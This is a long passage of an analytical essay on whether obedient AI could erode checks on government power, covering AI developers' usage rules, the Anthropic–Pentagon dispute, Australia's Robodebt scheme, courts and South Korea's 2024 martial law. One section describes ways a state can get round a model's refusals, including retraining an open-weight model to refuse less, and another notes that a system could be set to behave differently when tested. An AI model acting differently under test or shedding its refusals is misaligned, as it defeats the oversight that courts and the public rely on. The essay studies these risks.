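The leading developers have written rules against some of this. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic tells Claude to consider whether those gaining power are using a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution also absolutely forbids helping anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. An order to audit the opposition's donors in secret falls well short of that, but it should fail the test of fairness, accountability and openness, provided that Claude can tell what the order is for.

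OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. Its December 2025 version also told models not to enforce the law on their own initiative, for example by whistleblowing. A model that followed it might refuse to process the donor list, but would not report the list to anyone.

These rules don't necessarily cover models made for governments. Anthropic said in January 2026 that its constitution was for its mainline, general-access models, and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. Since March 2025 it has supplied the US military with a specialised model, Claude Gov. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov has some of the commercial model's protections but lacks the safeguard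 that can intervene during harmful use. It scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

A supplier can also remove a model's refusals at a customer's request. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to get the model to do the work. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, so this was probably the right decision. But it means a government model's refusals depend partly on what the company has agreed to.

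### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense is the best evidence of what happens when a supplier refuses. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

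In autumn 2025 the department had asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

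On 24 February 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

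Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

The department's case rested on a four-page memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic's terms went beyond the law and that the company wanted a say in operational decisions. As evidence, he later said that Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic replied that once it had delivered a model, it could not see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The military also tested every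 model before using it.

In August, the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had not behaved as if it really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the product he then called a danger. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

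In September a federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the second statute, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI is. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

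That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only objection. In its October petition for a rehearing by the full court, Anthropic argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

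Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November 2026. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the appeals court's decision lets the department keep Claude out of its systems. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Lin's order blocks the wider campaign.

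### How a state can get round a refusal

Anthropic was not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, although Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The government needed Anthropic's agreement only to use Claude for surveillance of Americans, not for the surveillance itself, and it had several ways to manage without that agreement.

The easiest way around a refusal is to find another vendor. Hegseth had a replacement within hours of the break, when OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In an internal memo that a news site published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater".

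Each additional supplier makes refusal a weaker check on a government, because an order that any one supplier could fill fails only if they all refuse. An order that needs 20 officials, by contrast, fails if any one of them refuses. If each supplier independently refuses with probability 0.8, the government fails 80 percent of the time with one possible supplier, 41 percent with four, and 11 percent with ten. Buying military AI from several companies, as Forethought advises, therefore makes an honest company's refusal easier to get around, although it gives better protection against a company that builds in secret loyalties to its own leaders.

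Suppliers may not decide independently, however. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If a company's engineers object to taking over work that a rival has refused, its managers may hesitate too. Punishing a supplier for refusing can make the others less likely to refuse. If the treatment of Anthropic lowered each supplier's chance of refusing from 0.8 to 0.5, the chance that all four would refuse would be only 6 percent. Punishment also affects companies that use the supplier's products. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers are advising contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products.

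A government can avoid vendors by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters. The developer cannot withdraw the government's copy or see how the government uses it, and government technicians can retrain it to refuse fewer requests. DOGE's tool for sorting employees' emails used such a model. Open-weight models are usually somewhat less capable than the best commercial ones, which may matter for planning a cyberattack but probably matters much less for reading bank statements.

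Compelling an unwilling supplier is harder. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it but did not, and it is unclear whether the act could force a developer to change its terms or retrain a model. Even if it could, the government would face the principal-agent problem again, because it would depend on unwilling engineers whose work few outsiders could judge.

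A state could also train its own model to avoid a supplier's terms, but it would need many chips and some scarce researchers. Those researchers could refuse too, though as government employees they might be easier to punish than a company. Some governments, such as China's, hardly need this option because they already have firm control over their country's developers.

A government that already has the model can also break the contract. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov or switch it off, so its prohibitions work only if officials respect them or someone reveals that they haven't. If the military used Claude for mass surveillance on a classified network, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak. The supplier's check therefore depends on the human insiders whom automation removes. The supplier has the most leverage before it hands over a model, or later, when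 the government wants a newer one.

How much the supplier can demand depends on what its rivals can offer. Mythos was valuable enough for officials to seek Anthropic's cooperation within weeks of calling the company a threat. A supplier that is far ahead can nearly have a veto, but only until a competitor catches up. The leader who wants to audit donors may never face such a veto, because many models can read tax files.

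### Who should decide

Hegseth publicly objected that "unelected tech executives" should not decide what the armed forces do. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If Congress has allowed a use of AI and the president wants it, a company that prevents it is overriding the people's representatives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues on practical grounds that commanders face too much uncertainty if a vendor whose product they rely on keeps control over lawful uses.

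Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and was declining to sell its product for two purposes. The department could still pursue both by other means. On this view, a company that won't sell leaves the government's powers unchanged, and the threat to democracy comes from a state that punishes it for refusing. The phrase "all lawful uses" also doesn't settle what is lawful. In practice, the executive decides first, and a court may not rule for years.

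The reply is convincing as long as the government can turn to another supplier, but that is also when a refusal protects people least. A supplier with no serious rival could stop an illegal purge of the opposition, but it could also stop a lawful policy that its executives disliked or thought bad for business. The IRS commissioner who locked Nixon's list in his safe was unelected too, but he had a legal duty to administer the tax laws fairly. Anthropic's managers have no comparable duty to the public when they decide what to sell.

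A government can plan around a few prohibitions it has read and signed in advance, and voters and legislators can argue about them if they are public. A company that decides case by case during an operation would have something much closer to the veto Hegseth feared, even if it offered exceptions as a concession. For that reason, Michael's complaint about having to phone Anthropic for an exception was a better argument than his warning about sabotage.

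## Courts and their dependence on time, evidence and compliance

If officials, AI systems and suppliers all comply with the order to audit the opposition's donors, the donors can still sue. A donor must first find out that the tax authority picked her for her politics. She must then show that the law lets her bring a case (known as *standing*), gather evidence and persuade a judge to order a halt. Even then, the audits stop only if the people running them obey the judge.

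A lawsuit can fail at any step, just as an order that needs 20 officials can fail at any one of them. This lawsuit has five steps, so a donor with a 70 percent chance at each has a 17 percent chance overall. If AI halved her chances of finding out and of getting evidence, that would fall to 4 percent. These numbers are invented, and they cover only one donor, when any of the forty thousand can try. Even if each had only an independent one-in-10,000 chance, there would be a 98 percent chance that at least one would win. But one person's victory may not help the others. In Australia, people won case after case for more than two and a half years while the government kept doing the same thing to everyone else.

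### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used automatic data matching to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, was simple automation, not modern AI. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the relevant fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

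Suppose a woman earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her average over the year is A$750 a fortnight, so the software would record A$750 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits. Under an invented rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it would calculate a debt of A$4,225, even though she owed nothing.

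Officials had previously looked into such mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the difference, and anyone who failed to do so got a debt. The government then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. By Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, as Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports. According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

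Some of these people went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The government could have appealed or changed the scheme, but it did neither. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, telling parliament that a royal commission had counted 424 tribunal decisions against averaging that the government neither appealed nor acted on more widely. He added that in over 500 tribunal cases the government's lawyers had never argued that the law allowed averaging. Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but he was citing the commission's findings. For 433,000 people, 424 decisions is about one per thousand.

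By not appealing, the government also kept the rulings private. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public (The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*), and later claimants' lawyers could then have used them. The manager of the government's appeals branch told the commission that she had never read the key ruling and that it was impossible to read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read robodebt ruling* (2023)).

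The government could also avoid a court ruling. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government cancelled the debt, then argued that the judge had nothing left to decide. Another claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November the government conceded that her debt had no proper legal basis. That month it also stopped raising debts based only on averaged income.

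Finding out who had known took much longer. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a A$112 million settlement of a class action in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive mistake was more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission, which could compel people to testify, then found new evidence. The victims went back to court with a claim for misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who know they are acting unlawfully or don't care whether they are. In June 2026 Beach set aside the old settlement and approved a new one with A$475 million in compensation. The affair has cost the government over A$2.4 billion (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)).

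The commission reported in July 2023. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, lists its findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income. The commission also thought that the bodies meant to check such schemes, including the tribunal, had done little to hinder this one, according to a briefing from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The commission existed only because the opposition had promised one and won an election, as described in Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The victims' second, larger settlement therefore depended in large part on the kind of election result that a leader who audits the opposition's donors is trying to prevent.

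### Finding out and proving it

Robodebt's victims received letters, but people whom a government watches in secret may never learn of it, and American courts have dismissed such people's cases for lack of standing. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected, by five votes to four, a challenge to a surveillance law by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups, because they couldn't prove that the government would intercept their communications. A few months later Edward Snowden leaked an order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could sue, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

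In that case, one person's leak gave the union standing to sue and much of its evidence. If AI staff had run the programme, the union might never have had a case.

AI could also make it harder to tell who did something. Lawfare gives the example of someone hacking a rival politician. A masked officer is still recognizable as an officer, but an AI agent working over the internet need not reveal that it belongs to a government. The politician might discover the hack and suspect the president but still be unable to name a defendant.

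Evidence is hardest to get in national security cases. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes two obstacles: secrecy rules keep outsiders from seeing how the government decides, and even insiders can't follow the reasoning of its AI systems. A judge with full security clearance could read every classified memo about an AI-selected target and still not learn why the system selected it. The judge may not even see the memos, since the American government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out, which sometimes ends the case.

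*Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from Deeks's book, adds that AI can make blame harder to assign. After a drone strike kills civilians, outsiders may not know whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If AI helped choose the target, the fault might also lie with the people who picked the training data, the engineers who set the system's priorities or the contractor that sold it. Freedom of information law does not apply to contractors. Deeks expects judges to assign blame rarely, because few such cases reach them, they know little about the technology and they tend to defer to the executive.

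Judges also rely on government lawyers to describe the technology correctly, so a court can approve something it hasn't understood even if nobody lies. Deeks recalls that the office overseeing American intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, even though they did not use AI, and misinformed the court that supervises them.

Outside national security, a government can lose a case because it does not explain how its system works. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that searched official data for likely welfare fraud. The government had refused to disclose how SyRI calculated risk, and the judges held that without this information nobody could check whether the intrusion into private life was justified. The outcome of such cases therefore depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If a donor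 must prove that the tax authority chose her for her politics, an unexplainable system makes her case harder to prove, whereas if the authority must justify its choice, the lack of an explanation counts against it.

### Orders that come too late, or that nobody obeys

A tax authority that can do 5,000 of these audits a year will complete about 400 in the month a judge might need for an urgent hearing. AI agents might complete all 40,000 in a week. The judge could still cancel the tax bills and order refunds, as the Australian government eventually refunded its Robodebt collections, but could not restore the donations that frightened people withheld before an election. According to Lawfare, such speed is likely to push victims towards seeking compensation afterwards, which is harder to win from the federal government and may not make up for the harm.

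Human officials can also act before a court can stop them. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told the US government to turn round planes carrying Venezuelans whom it was deporting under a wartime law from 1798. The planes went on to El Salvador, which imprisoned the men for four months. The government argued that Boasberg's written order did not cover people who had already left American airspace. He later found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt, but a divided appeals panel threw out that finding in August. A few hours were enough to defeat the order, and AI could let governments act that quickly in routine work such as tax audits.

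American court orders also protect fewer people than they used to. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges generally can't block a policy for people who haven't sued. Class actions remain possible, but the members of a class must share a common question. Robodebt's victims did, because the same faulty calculation produced all their debts. If an AI system found a separate, defensible reason to audit each of forty thousand donors, they could lack a common question and have to sue individually.

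A judge can fine or jail a person for contempt for disobeying an order, but neither penalty works on an AI agent. The judge can go after the official in charge of the agent, but punishing her for contempt usually requires a clear order that she knew about and could have followed. Suppose the order bans selecting people by party, and the software reaches the same donors through their postcodes and deductions. She may be able to say truthfully that she didn't know. If the judge wants her arrested anyway, the marshals who would make the arrest work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

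Courts rarely hold people in contempt, partly because so many people obey orders without it. An auditor who hears about an injunction will usually stop work, whatever her boss says, because she could be punished herself. A leader who wants to defy the court therefore has to persuade a thousand auditors to defy it too. When AI agents do the audits, the few people who control the system decide whether to comply. They can comply better than any human workforce, because one change stops every audit at once, but if they refuse, there are no human auditors who might stop on their own.

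### Do independent courts keep democracies alive?

The statistical evidence mostly favours courts. Gibler and Randazzo (2011), in *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding*, studied 163 countries from 1960 to 2000 and found that established independent judiciaries prevent shifts towards authoritarianism in every type of state. They also found that newly formed courts were associated with more regime collapses. People may not yet be in the habit of obeying new courts, or countries may tend to set up courts in unstable times.

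In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell, Hellmeier and colleagues (2021) asked separately what keeps a democracy from starting to decline and what saves it once decline has begun. They defined a decline as a sustained fall of at least 0.10 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. They found 96 such episodes between 1900 and 2019, beginning in about 2 percent of the years in which a democracy was at risk. Of the 84 episodes that had ended, only 19, or 23 percent, ended without democracy breaking down.

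Countries with stronger judicial constraints on the executive were less likely to begin a decline and more likely to survive one. Legislative constraints had no significant association with either outcome. The judicial effect was fairly small for the start of a decline, since even countries with moderately strong courts seldom begin one. Once a decline was under way, countries with low or middling judicial constraints had a much lower predicted chance of survival. This difference is roughly what one would expect from the base rates, because courts can't do much to lower a 2 percent risk of decline but could raise a 23 percent survival rate a lot.

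Boese and colleagues are right to make no firm causal claims, because their measure of judicial constraints includes whether the executive respects court rulings. A leader who respects rulings is presumably less inclined to destroy democracy, so the measure reflects the leader's restraint as well as the court's strength. The study uses the previous year's score, which helps only partly because leaders' intentions usually last longer than a year.

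Capture weakens courts further. Sobreira's *How Courts Die* describes top courts as prime targets for authoritarian leaders, who pack them, remove judges or cut their powers. Its six cases are Venezuela, Turkey, Hungary, Poland, El Salvador and Israel. In El Salvador, the new legislature dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber on its first day, in May 2021. Tsebelis expects a united governing party to overrule judges with new laws, and such a party can often replace the judges too. Courts may therefore appear to be strong checks mainly where the leader is weak.

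An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Of 100 declining democracies, half have strong leaders and half have weak ones. Strong leaders destroy democracy 90 percent of the time and weak leaders 40 percent, whether or not the courts are independent. But 40 of the 50 strong leaders capture their courts, compared with 10 of the 50 weak ones. Democracy then breaks down in 80 percent of the countries with captured courts and 50 percent of those with independent ones. A researcher who couldn't measure the leaders' strength would wrongly conclude that independent courts reduced the risk of breakdown by 30 percentage points.

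Courts probably have some effect, since Robodebt ended when a case finally reached a judge and the government expected to lose. But that depended on the government being willing to obey the ruling. Obedient AI would damage judicial review most where courts are still independent, because a leader who has already captured the judges gains little from hiding evidence from them.

### What AI could do for courts

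AI could also make some cases easier to win, because an AI system's instructions and outputs can be saved and read later, whereas a human auditor who dislikes the opposition can keep her reasons to herself. A court could also have an expert test the system by taking a thousand tax files, changing only the party that received the donation, and running them again. If the system opened an audit in 30 percent of the opposition versions and 3 percent of the others, opposition donors would have stronger evidence of bias than they could get from a human auditor, who can't judge the same file twice without being influenced by the first reading.

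The expert would need the same system that the authority had used, with the same instructions. Volkswagen sold millions of cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test, and a tax authority that wanted to hide something could similarly set up its system to behave differently when tested. Logs also help only if someone outside the executive can demand them and tell whether they are complete.

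The Lawfare article asks whether engineers could build government AI to comply with court orders automatically. Such a system could act on an order within seconds, which would address Boasberg's problem. But it would also let a single trial judge halt a national programme before any appeal, even if the judge was wrong. Somebody would also have to decide which orders counted and what ambiguous ones meant. If that person worked for the president, automatic compliance would add little to the president's promise to obey.

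Better tools for judges may be less contentious. Courts have often deferred to agencies because agencies know more, and the same scholars wonder how strong that reason would be if AI gave judges comparable expertise. Claimants could gain even more. Murphy described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between the government and the people it pursued, many of whom could not work out why their debts were wrong. A chatbot can explain income averaging to them in a minute and draft their appeal.

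If appeals were easy to file, they would soon exceed the tribunal's capacity. Had a tenth of the 433,000 people appealed, the tribunal would have received some 43,000 cases, more than three years' work at its rate of 13,000 decisions a year on all subjects. AI could help its members read faster, or the backlog might have embarrassed the government into stopping sooner. But the backlog might equally have left people waiting while the government kept deducting money from their benefits.

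Software could have read all 13,000 decisions and sent Carney's to the appeals manager the next morning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, along with open publication of significant rulings, disclosure of the algorithms behind automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Australian Government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Publication would probably have mattered more than internal alerts. The commission found that the department had "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the tribunal's decisions, so some people there already knew about them. Most claimants and journalists, who had a reason to act on the decisions when the department did not, were unaware of them.

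## Democracies

Australia held a royal commission into Robodebt because voters had changed the government. Voters in any democracy can end an abuse this way, but the next election may be years away. Until then, an order to audit the opposition's donors, for example, will be stopped only if someone has the power to stop it and is willing to use it. The constitution determines who has that power, and political parties strongly influence whether those people are willing to use it.

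### The same order in three countries

A leader would meet different obstacles in Britain, the United States and Germany:

| | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | One party's majority can usually change the law | Changing the law takes the House, the Senate and the president | Coalition partners have to agree |
| Execution | One national tax authority | One national tax authority | Tax offices of 16 states |
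| Review | Courts can stop unlawful audits, but Parliament can then change the law | Courts can strike down laws | Courts can strike down laws |
| Supply | One purchase covers the country | One purchase covers the country | The states develop much of their software jointly |
| Removing the leader | The governing party can do it at any time | Takes two-thirds of the Senate | Parliament has to elect a successor |

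In the United States, it would be a crime for the president or White House staff to order an audit of a particular taxpayer, because a 1998 law forbids them to request one. A British prime minister with a solid majority could repeal such a law fairly easily, but can also lose office faster than a US president.

In *Rule of law backsliding across regime types*, Kukec, Simon and Stenberg (2025) connect these differences to how parties behave. A parliamentary government falls if it loses its majority, so its MPs have a strong reason to vote together. A president stays in office even if his bills fail, so legislators from his party are freer to rebel. In a coalition, a partner party can refuse to cooperate from inside the government. From 2021 to 2024, Germany's chancellor was a Social Democrat and its finance minister led the Free Democrats. If the chancellor had wanted to audit his opponents'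 donors, he would have had to ask the leader of another party to arrange it.

Federalism increases the number of officials whose cooperation a national government needs. Germany's federal finance ministry can send instructions to the state tax offices, but it doesn't hire or promote their auditors, and some states will have governments led by opposition parties. AI could weaken this separation without any change to the constitution. The states already build tax software together because 16 separate systems would cost more. If they also shared an AI model that selected taxpayers for audit, whoever wrote its instructions could affect who is audited in all 16 states at once.

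### Six countries and their ruling parties

Kukec and colleagues studied six governments that tried to weaken the courts and other checks on their power. They compared countries with similar constitutions: Hungary with Britain (parliamentary), Poland with Romania (semi-presidential, where an elected president shares power with a prime minister) and the United States with Brazil (presidential and federal). The governments of Hungary, Poland and the United States got much further than the other three. Kukec and colleagues attribute this to party cohesion, arguing that formal vetoes hardly mattered where members of one party held the various offices and agreed to weaken the checks.

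Poland's president can veto any bill except the budget, and overriding him takes a three-fifths vote in the lower house. The Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, had a majority but not three-fifths, so President Andrzej Duda could have blocked most of its changes to the courts. Duda, who had belonged to the party until his election, signed nearly all of these changes, often unusually fast. In July 2017 he vetoed a plan to replace all the Supreme Court's judges, but he later signed a slightly amended version.

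Romania's president, Klaus Iohannis, came from the opposition. He eventually had to sign many of the government's bills, but he could delay them by sending them to the Constitutional Court first. The government's attack on the courts ended in 2019, when the two governing parties fell out over a mostly unrelated matter, their joint candidate for the presidency. The split was probably not the only cause, because Liviu Dragnea, the party leader who stood to gain most from weaker anti-corruption laws, had gone to prison a few months earlier.

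In Brazil, the party that Jair Bolsonaro had joined to run for president won only 10 percent of the seats in the lower house and 5 percent in the Senate. He refused to bargain for a majority in the usual way, and Congress, the Supreme Court and even state governors who shared his ideology opposed him. In Britain, Boris Johnson tried to suspend Parliament for five weeks in 2019, but the Supreme Court ruled the suspension unlawful after about two. He expelled 21 Conservative MPs who opposed him over Brexit and later had a large majority, but his MPs did not always protect him. A scandal over gatherings that broke the pandemic rules weakened his control, and in 2022 a revolt by his own ministers forced him out.

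Donald Trump kept control of the Republican Party while he was out of office. In 2020 enough officials of both parties had refused to help him overturn the election, but by 2025 Kukec and colleagues saw no noteworthy dissent in his party over his challenges to the constitution. "We are all afraid," said Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator. Dodds et al. (2024) found a similar sequence in Hungary and Poland, whose leaders had chaotic first terms, took firmer control of their parties while in opposition, and did much more damage to the courts after returning to power.

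The six cases show how a disciplined party can disable a veto, but not how often it does. Kukec and colleagues chose typical cases, in which cohesion and successful attacks on the courts went together. Suppose that 50 democracies had cohesive ruling parties and only five of those parties attacked the courts. A researcher who picked three typical cases from the five would get the same result, even though the other 45 parties had left the courts alone. Kukec and colleagues acknowledge that the method also misses leaders who gave up early because they expected to fail.

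Cohesion is also hard to separate from whether an attack on the courts succeeds. Kukec and colleagues judge cohesion partly by whether a party supported its leader's attack, and that support is much of what made the attack succeed. Cohesion also doesn't explain why Hungary's courts suffered more than Poland's, since both ruling parties were disciplined. Benaidja (2026) attributes much of that difference to the two-thirds majority of Hungary's ruling party, which let it rewrite the constitution.

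### Four routes to executive dominance

Some leaders manage without a party. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, compare 15 countries and describe four ways in which elected politicians erode democracy:

- In *legislative capture*, a disciplined party passes laws that weaken the other checks. This was the most common route, and the cases include India, Turkey and Poland.
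- In *plebiscitary override*, a popular leader without a majority in the legislature goes round it with a referendum. Rafael Correa became president of Ecuador although his party had no seats at all. He won a vote to elect an assembly, which wrote a new constitution and took over the legislature's work.
- In an *executive power grab*, the leader bypasses or shuts down the other branches. Kais Saied, Tunisia's president, closed parliament in 2021 with the army's support.
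- In *elite collusion*, rival politicians share power among themselves at the voters' expense. This may never produce a dominant leader, but in Nicaragua it helped Daniel Ortega back into the presidency.

Saied was elected as an independent, so a cohesive party isn't necessary for every attack on democracy. It is necessary mainly for attacks made through the legislature.

Obedient AI can write speeches and draft bills, but it would help a leader least with winning the necessary votes in the legislature or a referendum. It would be more useful afterwards, when somebody has to apply the new laws. In a power grab, the leader has no lawful authorisation and depends on other people acting quickly and illegally. Riedl and colleagues list the attitude of the armed forces among the factors that decide whether a power grab succeeds. Tunisia's army backed Saied, whereas Malawi's refused to go along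 with attempted power grabs, and in Brazil one faction of the military resisted a coup after Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea is the best-documented recent case. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had cut President Yoon Suk Yeol's budget and impeached several of his officials. Yoon declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024.

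The constitution requires the Cabinet to discuss such a declaration beforehand, though it doesn't have to agree. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that Yoon called 11 Cabinet members to his office, and that several testified that he had simply told them his decision. He called nine others too late or not at all. He also went ahead without the required signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers.

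Within minutes, soldiers entered the National Election Commission, took the night staff's phones and photographed the computer systems. A decree in force from 23:00 banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed the Assembly's gates, reopened them to lawmakers for about half an hour, then closed them again. Some lawmakers climbed over the wall.

Special forces were supposed to arrive by helicopter, but they needed clearance to fly over central Seoul. A colonel at the Capital Defense Command refused it three times because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. Army headquarters eventually approved the flight, and the first helicopters landed at about 23:48, some forty minutes late.

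Meanwhile, the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had told the head of military counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung, to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Speaker and the party leaders. Yeo asked the deputy head of the national intelligence service for help. Yoon had already phoned the deputy and told him to support Yeo, but the deputy decided not to.

Soon after 00:30, soldiers broke windows and entered the main building, where Assembly staff had piled furniture against the doors. Yoon phoned the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict, published in English as *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, he told Kwak and others to break down the doors and drag everyone out. Kwak's men never forced their way into the chamber. Another officer, Cho Sung-hyun, had received a similar order and told reinforcements not to cross the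 bridge to the Assembly.

At 01:02 all 190 lawmakers present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. They needed 151 votes. The soldiers began to leave, and at 04:30 the Cabinet lifted martial law.

The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens who had resisted and to "the passive performance of duties by the military and police". That was the judges' assessment of a single night, and it doesn't show which of the two mattered more. The soldiers at the election commission and most of the police did follow orders. So did the men from Yoon's old high school whom he had appointed to key posts, including Kim and Yeo. Much of the hesitation came from lower-ranking people he hadn't chosen.

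### What AI could have done that night

Nobody used obedient AI in the attempt. The table shows which steps systems like those of late 2026 could have taken over if the government had already installed them.

| Step | Could obedient AI have done it? |
|---|---|
| Cabinet discussion and signatures | No, but Yoon ignored the requirement anyway |
| Clearing the helicopters to fly | Yes |
| Finding the 14 people | Yes, with access to phone and camera data |
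| Passing orders to units and tracking whether they obeyed | Yes |
| Copying the election commission's data | Mostly, once it had access to the computers |
| Blocking the gates | No, this took police officers |
| Dragging lawmakers out of the chamber | No, this took soldiers |
| Voting to end martial law | No |
| Removing the president from office | No |

AI might have changed the outcome without replacing any soldiers. If software had cleared the helicopters at the first request, the troops would have landed at about 23:08, 41 minutes after Yoon's announcement. By then, probably far fewer than 151 lawmakers could have reached the chamber. A system that tracked units would also have shown headquarters that Cho's reinforcements had stopped at the bridge, and someone could have ordered them to continue.

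Yoon had gained control of the top of the army by appointing loyalists, but he did not control the middle ranks, where a colonel could delay an operation by asking what a flight was for. Much of these officers' work consists of checking orders, passing them on and reporting back, which AI can do. If AI had done this work, the soldiers at the doors of the National Assembly could still have refused their orders, but they would have had less time to think, and lawmakers would have had less time to get there.

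A plotter could not have counted on this, because the government would have had to automate flight clearance long before, for ordinary reasons. A well-designed system would also have required a stated purpose, but an obedient one would have accepted whatever purpose the president's staff typed in.

Robots that could carry struggling people out of a building would change the answers about the gates and the chamber. Armed drones could already have kept lawmakers away, but only by threatening or killing them, and many of Yoon's helpers might have refused to support that.

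### Removing and trying a president

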